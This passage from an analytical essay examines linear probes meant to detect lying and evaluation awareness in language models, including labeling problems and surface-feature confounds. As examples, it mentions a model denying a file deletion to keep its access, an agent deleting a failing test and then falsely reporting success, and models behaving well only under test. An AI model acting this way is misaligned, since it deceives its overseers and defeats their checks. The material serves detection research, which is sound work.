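Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, used more closely matched stories to test whether a lie has to be false. Federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is really at the grocery store. When Jacob tried to mislead the agents by saying she was at the store, 78% of people judged that he had lied or had not told the truth. When he honestly said she was at her brother's house, only 8% did. This fits the standard definition, which requires the speaker to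 believe the statement is false but doesn't require it to be false.

But the result depended on which answers people could choose from. In a second experiment, they could also say that Jacob had tried to lie and failed. When his statement was true, 88% chose that answer and 5% said that he had succeeded in lying. In a third experiment, people chose between "actually did lie" and "only thinks he lied", and 10% said that he actually did. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false, and that people in the first experiment had called Jacob a liar to acknowledge his perspective or to criticize his intentions.

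Other researchers objected that these answer choices had led people to consider whether the statement was true. When they reworded the choices, 81% called the true statement a lie, as Adha recounts, and 58% still did so after a reminder that it was true. In *Lying, Fast and Slow*, Turri and Turri then asked people to describe a dishonest statement in one word, without suggesting any. When the statement was false, 58% used "lie" or a related word, compared with 20% when it was true. Turri and Turri now thought the evidence might best fit a prototype concept of lying, in which falsity is typical but not strictly necessary.

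A probe can be built without settling this debate. Turri and Turri point out that a brain scan might one day reveal where a speaker believes someone is, but not where that person really is. They therefore suggest that lie detectors are better described as dishonesty detectors. Similarly, a probe reads only a model's activations, so it has no access to facts that the model has got wrong. Believed falsity is therefore a more realistic target than actual falsity.

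### What different labels teach a probe

The same three elements can be used to compare the cases that a lie probe is likely to meet.

| Case | Example | False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A model names a minister who has since left office | yes | no | no |
| Sarcasm | "Lovely weather", during a storm | yes | yes | no |
| Acting | An actor says "I am the king of Denmark" | usually | usually | no |
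| Misleading truth | Mary says that her ex-boyfriend has been ill | no | no | yes |
| Instructed lie | A model told to answer falsely says that Paris is in Italy | usually | usually | unclear |
| Strategic lie | A model denies deleting a file so that it can keep its access | usually | yes | yes |

Datasets for lie and deception probes differ in which elements of a lie they vary. Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements about cities vary falsity. They presumably vary belief too, since the model has learned most of these facts, but none of the statements is an attempt to deceive. Nothing in this data would train a probe to respond to true statements meant to mislead.

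Instructed lies come from prompts such as "You are a deceptive assistant", which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) pairs with "You are a truthful assistant". A model that follows the first instruction probably represents its answers as false, but the person who gave the instruction knows they are false. In role-play, one character tries to deceive another, while the model may only be writing fiction. Probes trained on these datasets may all be called deception probes, but they are trained on different concepts, so a probe that works on one kind of lie may fail on another.

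### Establishing what a model believes and wants

Strategic lies worry safety researchers most and are the hardest to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. To apply this label to an example, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues argue that current examples seldom establish either.

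It can be hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out to play. It could be trying to fool its owner, or it could just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may also have learned a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe something false.

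Role-play raises a different problem. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, the model plays a guard at a secret facility after a possible security breach. The President visits and asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own posture and "unwavering" expression, as a novelist might. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed in the President at all, and when they asked it who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have made the model suspicious, so its guesses are weak evidence of what it believed during the scene. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes the related difficulty that role-play lets a model simulate personas with very different beliefs.

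A model may also say something false because it is following instructions. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. The false answer was deliberate but probably not meant to deceive the user, since the model disclosed it.

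Prompts may even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this identity under most questioning. If it had come to believe it was Qwen, its answers were honest errors, not lies. It might only have been following instructions, but this is less likely because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. However, a model could also treat "pretend" as a weaker instruction.

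Smith and colleagues explain why these cases are hard to settle. If you know what an animal wants, you can often infer what it believes from what it does. A dog that wants food and ignores a cupboard probably doesn't know there is food inside. Researchers are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model. In an ordinary conversation, the model's only actions are more words, so it is unclear which of two conflicting statements shows what it believes.

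### Ways around the problem

The most direct workaround is to drop the intention to deceive and label knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false. This excludes misleading truths but keeps strategic lies. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, take this approach and accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a tool.
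- The model says it when the researchers remove a pressure to deny it.
- The model learned it in training, and could not have done well there otherwise.

The first test is the easiest to apply because it requires only the transcript. If a tool reports that a program crashed and the model tells the user that it ran, the label is "knowing falsehood". But a model that misread the report would get the same label. The second test assumes that pressure changes what a model says but not what it believes, and the Qwen example calls that assumption into question. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that only 0.74% of their labels are wrong, based on another AI model's application of a similar definition. The labels therefore follow the definition consistently, but the definition itself may not correctly identify beliefs.

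Another option is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If the model writes that it will hide something from the user, the example is easy to label. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write it down, so a probe may learn to recognize deception only when the model spells it out. Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may be able to deceive without spelling it out.

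Researchers can also train a model to lie about something specific. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to say the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned the answer as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

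They then trained 13 models of their own and looked for the hidden beliefs in other tasks. One model, trained to believe that the user was female, denied knowing the user's gender, but when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. This is better evidence than a bare statement because the task did not ask about the belief. Cooney and colleagues still relied on the chain of thought to verify the beliefs. They acknowledge that this is circular. Showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so their method can only provide examples of lies that some existing method can detect.

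Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that act through tools, since a model's actions can contradict its words. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test and then report that every test passed, leaving evidence of both the deletion and the false report. But such cases have many possible explanations, including a habit that training happened to reward. Finally, researchers could train a probe on simple lies and hope that it also detects strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might work, but nobody can confirm it without trustworthy examples of strategic deception.

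How certain researchers need to be about the labels depends on what the probe is for. Cooney and colleagues note that a probe used alongside other auditing tools could be useful even if it detected misbehaviour in general. For that purpose, it may be enough to label what models do. But a safety case might rest on the claim that a model almost certainly does not believe it has a particular goal. To test a probe for that use, researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes.

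## What fitting a direction keeps from the examples

A fitting procedure reduces the labeled examples to a direction w and a constant b. A difference-of-means probe uses only the average of each group, while other common probes depend mostly on the few examples nearest the boundary. The two kinds can give different directions for the same examples, and each can pick up surface features that the other ignores.

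### Comparing a case with two averages

A simple prototype model of "car" stores an average car and an average non-car, then classifies a new picture by whichever average is nearer. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The model answers "car" when

|z − μ₊|² < |z − μ₋|²

Multiplying out both sides gives

|z|² − 2μ₊·z + |μ₊|² < |z|² − 2μ₋·z + |μ₋|²

The term |z|² cancels, and rearranging the rest gives

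(μ₊ − μ₋)·z > (|μ₊|² − |μ₋|²) / 2

The left side is a weighted sum of the activations and the right side is a fixed number, so the boundary is flat. It is perpendicular to μ₊ − μ₋, the difference of means. A difference-of-means probe with this threshold is therefore a prototype model. The boundary lies halfway between the two averages, and a different threshold would shift it without turning it.

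However, the probe's score doesn't quite measure typicality. On the prototype view, the most typical car is closest to the average car. The score measures how far a case lies past the midpoint between the two averages, in the direction of the car average, so it keeps rising beyond the average car. With a single activation, a car average of 1 and a non-car average of 0, a case at 1 scores 0.5 and a case at 5 scores 4.5. The highest-scoring cases may therefore be exaggerated ones.

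Averages also leave out how much the examples vary and which features occur together. In *Comparing decision bound and exemplar models of categorization*, Maddox and Ashby (1993) explain that the best possible boundary between two groups with bell-shaped distributions is flat if the groups have the same variances and covariances, and a quadratic curve if they don't. Even when the best boundary is flat, the difference of means may point the wrong way unless the examples vary equally in all directions. However, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite evidence that the difference of means, being simpler, is more robust to noise than a fitted classifier.

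### When a surface feature outweighs the concept

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is the concept feature, which is 1 if the picture shows a car and 0 otherwise. The second is a surface feature, which is k if the picture shows a road and 0 otherwise, where k is how strongly the layer responds to roads. In the training set, 90% of the pictures with a car and 10% of the pictures without one show a road.

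The average car is (1, 0.9k) and the average non-car is (0, 0.1k), so the difference of means is (1, 0.8k). The point halfway between the averages is (0.5, 0.5k), which gives a threshold of 0.5 + 0.4k². The table shows w·z for each kind of picture at two values of k.

| Picture | Activations | Share of its group | k = 1 (threshold 0.9) | k = 2 (threshold 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | (1, k) | 90% of cars | 1.8, car | 4.2, car |
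| Car in a museum | (1, 0) | 10% of cars | 1.0, car | 1.0, not a car |
| Empty road | (0, k) | 10% of non-cars | 0.8, not a car | 3.2, car |
| Living room | (0, 0) | 90% of non-cars | 0, not a car | 0, not a car |

When k is 1, the probe classifies every picture correctly. When k is 2, it gets every atypical member (the car in a museum) and every lookalike (the empty road) wrong. Its accuracy is still 90%, because those cases are rare. Its AUROC is 0.99, because it misorders only the pairs that match a museum car with an empty road, which are 10% × 10% = 1% of all pairs. On museum cars and empty roads alone, the AUROC would be 0.

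The direction at k = 2 is (1, 1.6), so the concept feature still contributes to every score. A direction can therefore contain the concept and still fail on every case where the concept is present without the surface feature, or the reverse.

The change happens at k² = 1.25, or k of about 1.12. More generally, if the surface feature is present in a share p of the positives and 1 − p of the negatives, with p above one half, the probe classifies the atypical members and lookalikes correctly as long as

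k² < 1 / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.6, the surface feature could be 2.2 times as large as the concept feature without causing errors. With p = 1, when the two features always occur together, the probe follows whichever is larger.

### Which feature a probe follows

The same result holds in a space with thousands of activations. Suppose feature A shifts the activations by a vector a, and feature B shifts them by a vector b. Every positive example has both features and every negative example has neither, so the difference of means is a + b. A new case with A but not B lies at (a − b)/2 from the halfway point, and its score is

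(a + b)·(a − b) / 2 = (|a|² − |b|²) / 2

This is positive if a is longer than b. The probe therefore tracks the feature that moves the activations further, even if the researcher meant to capture the other one.

Researchers used 37 features of text to test which feature a probe follows in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They trained each probe on passages in which two features always occurred together, then tested it on passages that separated them. For example, they trained a probe to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. If the probe grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code, it was following language, and if it grouped it with English prose, it was following the presence of code.

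They repeated this for 663 pairs of features and gave each feature a single number, its feature strength. The difference between two strengths predicted how firmly a probe would follow one feature over the other, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts the result of a game. When they left out one pair, the results from the other pairs correctly predicted which feature the probe would follow 96.5% of the time. A feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the average activations, as the formula suggests. Their probes used logistic regression with strong regularization (a penalty on large weights), which gives a direction close to the difference of means.

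The strongest features included the passage's language and "leetspeak", a style that replaces letters with digits. Both affect the whole text. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and writers referring to themselves as AIs were among the weakest. A passage counted as "lying" if it asserted something clearly false, so that result is about falsity. The ranking was almost the same in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. So if the lies in a dataset also differ from the honest statements in language or style, a probe trained on it is likely to detect language or style.

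Making the weaker feature more obvious, for example by writing passages in which every sentence was absurdly false, changed which feature the probe followed in only one pair. Telling the model in the prompt which feature to look for also had little effect on the probe, although it often worked when the researchers retrained the whole model as a classifier. These experiments used generated passages with two perfectly matched features. Real datasets usually have partial overlap and many surface features, so feature strength may predict less about them.

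### The examples nearest the boundary

Many researchers fit probes with a support vector machine or logistic regression instead of averages. A support vector machine maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression tends towards the same direction if a flat boundary can separate the examples, there is no regularization and training runs for long enough. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that ordinary stochastic gradient descent leads to this maximum-margin direction, whereas Adam, another popular training algorithm, gives significantly different directions.

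A maximum-margin probe would classify all the car pictures correctly, even with k = 2. Its direction would be (1, 0), because giving any weight to roads would bring the museum cars and the empty roads closer to the boundary. One picture of each would be enough to produce this direction, however many ordinary cars the set contained. This suggests that the probe uses a surface feature only when the concept feature can't classify the examples correctly by itself.

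Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this is wrong. Their Lemma 3.1 assumes conditions that favour the concept:

- Separate activations hold the concept feature and the surface feature.
- The concept feature alone can classify every training example correctly.
- The activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no constant b.

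A maximum-margin probe that uses only the concept feature will have a few training examples nearest its boundary. If the surface feature can also separate those examples by label, a maximum-margin probe that can use both features will give the surface feature some weight, even if the surface feature doesn't predict the label for any other example.

Four examples show why. The positives are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negatives are the same points with both signs flipped, (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first number is the concept feature, and its sign always matches the label. The second is the surface feature, and its sign matches the label only half the time, which is chance level.

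The direction (1, 0) uses only the concept feature and classifies all four examples correctly. Its margin is 1, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The surface feature happens to have the right sign for both of these. If the direction turns towards the surface feature by an angle θ, it becomes (cos θ, sin θ), and the distances of the two positives from the boundary are

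distance of (1, 1) = cos θ + sin θ

distance of (3, −1) = 3 cos θ − sin θ

The negatives are mirror images of the positives, so their distances are the same. Turning the direction by 10° increases the first distance from 1 to 1.16 and reduces the second from 3 to 2.78. The margin is the smaller of the two, so it grows until 45°, where both distances are 1.41. Any further turn reduces both. The direction with the largest margin therefore gives the two features equal weight.

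The general proof uses the same idea. Turning the direction by a small angle of θ radians reduces the concept feature's contribution by a fraction of only about θ²/2, while the surface feature's contribution grows in proportion to θ. If the surface feature has the right sign for the nearest examples, a small enough turn always moves them further from the boundary. The other examples start further away, so a small enough turn doesn't make them the nearest.

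The extra weight causes errors on new cases. An atypical member at (1, −2) scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe rejects it, and a lookalike at (−1, 2) scores 1, so the probe accepts it. A probe that used only the concept feature would get both right. The difference of means would too, because the group averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0) and the surface feature cancels out. Balancing the surface feature across the two groups therefore protects a difference-of-means probe, but not necessarily a maximum-margin one. In the car pictures, by contrast, the difference of means was the probe that failed.

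Kumar and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a probe for gender in a model that predicts people's professions. If profession correlates with gender among the examples nearest the boundary, the probe will partly measure profession. Using it to erase gender from the model would damage information about profession. The lemma describes an idealized case, since real networks seldom keep each feature in its own activations. It also shows only that the probe gives the surface feature some weight, which could be too little to cause errors.

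### Comparing a case with every example

An exemplar model keeps all the examples. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) introduced the context model, in which each stored example counts toward its own category, and the examples most similar to the new item count most. Similarity falls off around each stored example separately, so the boundary between categories is generally curved and can bend around clusters. Kernel methods, a family of machine-learning classifiers, work in much the same way.

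A model with a curved boundary can learn categories that no linear probe could learn from the same features. For example, statements about cities might produce two activations, one that is 1 if the city is in the country mentioned and another that is 1 if the statement contains "not".

| Statement | City in that country? | Contains "not"? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | yes |
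| Paris is not in Italy | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Paris is in Italy | 0 | 0 | no |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | no |

The true and false statements have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is zero. No other direction separates them either. For any w and b, the scores of the two true statements add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two false ones. Separating them would require the first total to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

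By contrast, an exemplar model can classify all four statements correctly. Suppose it has stored all four and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. "Paris is in France" has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy, 0.04 to the other true statement and 0.2 to each of the false ones. Its total similarity is 1.04 to the true statements and 0.4 to the false ones, so the model classifies it as true with a probability of 72%. By the same calculation, the right answer is also the more probable one for the other three statements.

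### Whether people prefer flat boundaries

Categories are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them. On the prototype view, people should find such categories easier to learn, because they can classify examples by adding up the evidence from each feature. *Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) tested this in four experiments and found no evidence that linear separability was a major constraint on learning.

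In the last experiment, people sorted photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile. One group learned linearly separable categories, in which a face belonged if it had two of three features. The other group learned categories that no weighted sum of the features could separate. Average similarity within and between categories was the same for both groups, and they made about the same number of errors.

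*Revisiting the linear separability constraint* (Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, 2020) points out weaknesses in this result. Each group had only 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 mastered their categories. Those learning the inseparable categories were right 65% of the time, about what they would have scored by using a single feature. When Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with 270 students and simple shapes, the inseparable categories were easier. Students were right 80.6% of the time on them during training, compared with 74.5% on the separable ones. An exemplar model predicts this advantage because the inseparable categories contained more pairs of very similar members.

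Other results are less favourable to the exemplar view. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) argues that earlier studies relied on small categories that were hard to tell apart. Its results suggest that prototypes and linear separability may matter more when categories are larger and more distinct. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, offer another explanation for Levering and colleagues' result. They point out that the inseparable categories could be described by a shorter rule using "and" and "or", so people may have found the rule sooner.

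Rosedahl and Ashby then used categories that are hard to put into words. They showed 120 students striped discs that varied in stripe width and angle, and matched the linearly separable and inseparable categories as closely as they could. Separability made no difference, but people learned more slowly when the researchers stretched the separable categories parallel to the boundary. The stretching made the members of each category less alike but left the centre of each category and the best boundary unchanged, so it shouldn't matter to someone who relies only on averages.

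Maddox and Ashby describe another possibility, decision bound theory, in which people learn the boundary itself and only need to know which side of it something falls on to classify it. In earlier experiments with rectangles and circles, practised learners' choices followed a roughly straight boundary or a curved one, depending on which was best. The theory resembles logistic regression, which also adjusts a boundary directly, except that a linear probe's boundary can't curve.

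| View of concepts | Similar classifier | What it keeps from the examples | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Explicit rule | The rule | Depends on the rule |
| Prototype | Nearest average, or difference of means | Two averages | Flat |
| Exemplar | Vote weighted by similarity | Every example | Usually curved |
| Decision bound | Logistic regression or support vector machine | The boundary | Flat for a linear probe |
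| Theory | None in particular | Beliefs about causes, which the features would have to supply | Depends on the features |

People can therefore learn categories that a linear probe could not learn from the same features. In these experiments, however, the researchers chose a few simple features in advance, and results for natural images depend heavily on how one represents the images. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019) reports over 500,000 human judgements of 10,000 images from ten categories. When the researchers used features learned from data, including those from deep networks, simple prototype models predicted people's choices better than exemplar models did. With good features, category averages can apparently be enough to predict people's choices, even though people aren't limited to using averages.

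### What earlier layers have already computed

A linear probe is applied after the network's earlier layers have transformed the input, and those transformations need not be linear. Suppose one of them computes a third number for each statement about Paris, which is 1 when exactly one of the first two numbers is 1 and 0 otherwise. The average true statement is now (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the average false one is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The difference of means, which failed with only the first two numbers, is now (0, 0, 1) and separates the true statements from the false ones exactly.

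A linear probe could also apply a definition. If a layer has separate activations for "unmarried", "adult" and "male", each either 0 or 1, a probe that adds them and applies a threshold of 2.5 accepts only cases with all three. If a layer represents the species of an animal's parents, a linear probe could still classify a raccoon as a raccoon after someone had altered it to look like a skunk. The probe would be using a property that matters on the theory view, though the probe itself contains no theory. A flat boundary therefore doesn't show that a probe has captured only resemblance.

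Language models compute some properties that go beyond the wording of their input. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects and had it supply the words. For example, "Earth's natural satellite" and a description of a glowing object in the night sky should both lead to "moon". They then sorted the model's internal representations of the objects into categories such as animals and food. A prototype method, which compares each object with the average of each category, was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the same method on older word embeddings. An exemplar method did about as well. Averages therefore work well on representations that the model inferred from descriptions, but this doesn't show that the model classifies by causes, because animals also resemble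 each other more than they resemble food.

Even if a layer has computed the right property, a stronger surface feature in the same layer can still dominate the fitted direction, as the road did in the car pictures. The relative strength of features also changes from layer to layer. In the feature-strength experiments, the language of a passage was strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle ones, where argumentative structure became one of the strongest features. Choosing a middle layer might therefore reduce the influence of language, but falsity was still among the weakest features at every layer.

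## Choosing examples so that format and context do not give away the label

A researcher can choose photographs in which roads don't predict the label, even though they can't control how strongly a layer responds to roads. If half of the pictures with a car and half of the pictures without one show a road, the road cancels out of the difference of means. This is a crossed design, in which each value of one property occurs equally often with each value of the other. Crossing is easy for cars and roads but harder for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, because real tests and real requests differ in many ways besides their purpose.

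Safety researchers study evaluation awareness because a model that recognizes a safety test could behave well only during the test. Asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest to it that it is, so several groups have looked for signs of this awareness in the model's activations instead.

### What the first probes seemed to show

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" and recorded the model's activations once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no". They used the difference between the mean activations for the two answers as the probe's direction. They tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half of them multiple-choice test questions and half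 real user requests. It had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. On four datasets used to test models for deception, the probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests. They concluded that these tests may already look artificial to models.

The probe's mistakes suggest another explanation, that it responds to requests that look like test questions. It also flagged ordinary users' requests that resembled benchmark problems, such as one to find the three least common values in a list of numbers, even though the user wasn't testing the model.

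Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same questions and SAD prompts on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured awareness as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at each model's best layer, so an AUROC of 0.3 counted as much as one of 0.7. They reported that awareness grows with model size as a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend and which they suspected had been trained on benchmark data. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the test on 11 models, including six from Qwen. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as model size increased.

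All three studies scored their probes on the SAD prompts, whose format varies with their purpose. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that the words of these prompts alone separate the two halves with an AUROC of 0.993. A high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects tests, since the probe may only detect multiple-choice questions.

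### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the context of a prompt (a test or ordinary use) with its format (a benchmark's fixed layout or free text). This required four groups of prompts:

- Test questions in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three widely used benchmarks.
- Ordinary requests in free text were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT.
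- For ordinary requests in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems.
- Test items in free text were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.

Devbunova trained a standard probe on the usual contrast, benchmark questions against free-text requests. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the requests 113, so Devbunova sampled requests to match the questions' length distribution. This left 1,076 prompts on each side. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups, holding out a fifth of the prompts for testing. Both probes used logistic regression on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

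| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | evaluation | benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | evaluation | free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | ordinary use | free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | ordinary use | benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

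The standard probe followed format in every row, and the results were almost the same at the other layers. The probe responded to layout rather than formality. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in an academic tone but kept them as free text, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

Rewriting examples can add new surface features. At first, some of the multiple-choice versions contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in, and the standard probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests. After Devbunova removed the answers, which had hidden part of the effect of format, the probe flagged 94% to 95%.

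### Whether the crossed probe learned context

The crossed probe's success is harder to interpret, because its test prompts came from the same four groups as its training prompts. Although format no longer predicted the label, the source of the prompts still did. Every evaluation prompt came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every ordinary prompt came from ShareGPT, so the probe may have learned to recognize these datasets.

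A linear probe on thousands of activations can fit almost any labels for a few points, and four tight clusters of prompts would be little harder to fit than four points. So the probe could probably also learn a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and free-text requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. Training a probe on that grouping would be a useful check. If it did as well as the crossed probe, the 7.2% and 100% would not be evidence that the crossed probe had learned a concept of evaluation.

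The crossed probe's 100% is suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue, without the question that would follow it in a test, need not contain any sign of a test. Even a perfect detector of tests would miss such a line, so the standard probe's 0% is not clearly a mistake. The crossed probe presumably relied on some other feature of the MuTual lines, perhaps their length. They are shorter than the other prompts because Devbunova matched lengths only for the standard contrast. Devbunova describes these lines as only a proxy for conversational tests.

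Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers wrote to test models, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A probe that detected tests should have flagged at least some of these requests, unless the model could not distinguish them from real harmful requests.

A fairer test uses a probe that was not trained on the four groups. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, computed directions in ten Gemma models using the method and questions of Nguyen and colleagues, then used them to score Devbunova's prompts. The AUROC at each model's best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75. This is better than guessing, but choosing the best of 25 or more layers after seeing the results inflates the figure. The average over all layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. At most, a modest signal remains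 when format does not predict the label.

The models' own answers were no better. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify the same prompts, the best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts. Across models, performance on the transcripts didn't predict performance on the crossed prompts, so the two tests may measure different abilities.

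They also trained a logistic regression probe on the original SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out ones, where its AUROC stayed above 0.98. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same prompts. They took the logistic regression result as evidence of a representation that doesn't depend on format. However, the rewriting only added the same fixed text before or after every prompt, such as an instruction to reply in a particular data format, so multiple-choice questions were still multiple-choice. The result shows that the added text did not hide the difference between the two halves of SAD, but that difference could still be one of format.

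### Regressing out a confound

Sometimes a researcher can't collect new examples and has to correct for a confound afterwards. One method is to predict each activation from the surface feature and keep only what the prediction leaves over, called the residual:

r = z − ẑ

Here ẑ is the prediction for the activations z. In the earlier car example, the first activation was 1 for a car and the second was k for a road. A road appeared with 90% of cars and 10% of non-cars. With equal numbers of cars and non-cars, the first activation averages 0.9 among pictures with a road and 0.1 among pictures without one. Subtracting these averages gives the residuals below.

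| Picture | Share of its group | Car activation | Prediction from road | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 90% of cars | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Car in a museum | 10% of cars | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Empty road | 10% of non-cars | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Living room | 90% of non-cars | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The second activation's residual is zero for every picture, because the presence of a road predicts that activation exactly. The first activation's average residual is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for cars and −0.18 for non-cars. The difference of means was (1, 0.8k) before the correction and is now (0.36, 0), so it points only along the car feature, however strongly the layer responds to roads.

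The correction has a price, since the gap between cars and non-cars shrinks from 1 to 0.36. If the surface feature is present in a share p of the positives and 1 − p of the negatives, the remaining gap is

4p(1 − p)

This is 1 when p is 0.5 (the crossed design) and 0 when p is 1. Regression can correct for partial overlap between the confound and the concept, but it removes both when they always occur together.

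Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, applied this method to a case of complete overlap. They wanted to know whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently, and took 250 problems of each kind from a different benchmark:

- deduction, or applying rules, from LogiQA 2.0
- induction, or generalizing from observed patterns, from ARC-Challenge
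- abduction, or choosing the best explanation, from αNLI

Sahoo and colleagues found that a linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. When they regressed out each problem's source, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation between kinds of reasoning.

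This conclusion goes too far, because source and kind of reasoning were the same variable in their data. A regression on source predicts roughly the average activations of each problem's benchmark, so subtracting the prediction leaves all three groups with nearly the same average. If the model did have a feature that was 1 for deductive problems and 0 for the others, the subtraction would bring its average to about zero in every group, just as it would for a feature that detected LogiQA's layout. When the group averages are equal, the best weights for a logistic regression are all zero, so accuracy would have fallen to about chance whatever had originally separated the groups.

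Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment may remove genuine signal. They leave to future work a milder version that would regress out only option count and response length. Another of their results suggests that the milder version would not bring accuracy down to chance, because the probe told LogiQA and ARC problems apart almost perfectly even though both have four options. Vocabulary or subject matter could explain this, but so could the kind of reasoning.

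They also compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description was the intended one for 42.5% of solutions, not far above the 33.3% expected by chance. This fits their view that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks, although similarity to a short description is a crude measure of the reasoning a solution uses.

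The experiment shows that the original 100% score was no evidence for separate representations of different kinds of reasoning, because a probe that recognized only the benchmarks would have scored the same. Testing whether such representations exist would require different problems, such as deductive, inductive and abductive ones that share a format and vocabulary, as Sahoo and colleagues propose.

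### What minimal pairs leave uncontrolled

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the concept. Any topic, length or layout that both prompts share cancels out of the difference of means. But the words that express the concept still differ, and a probe may learn those words instead of the concept.

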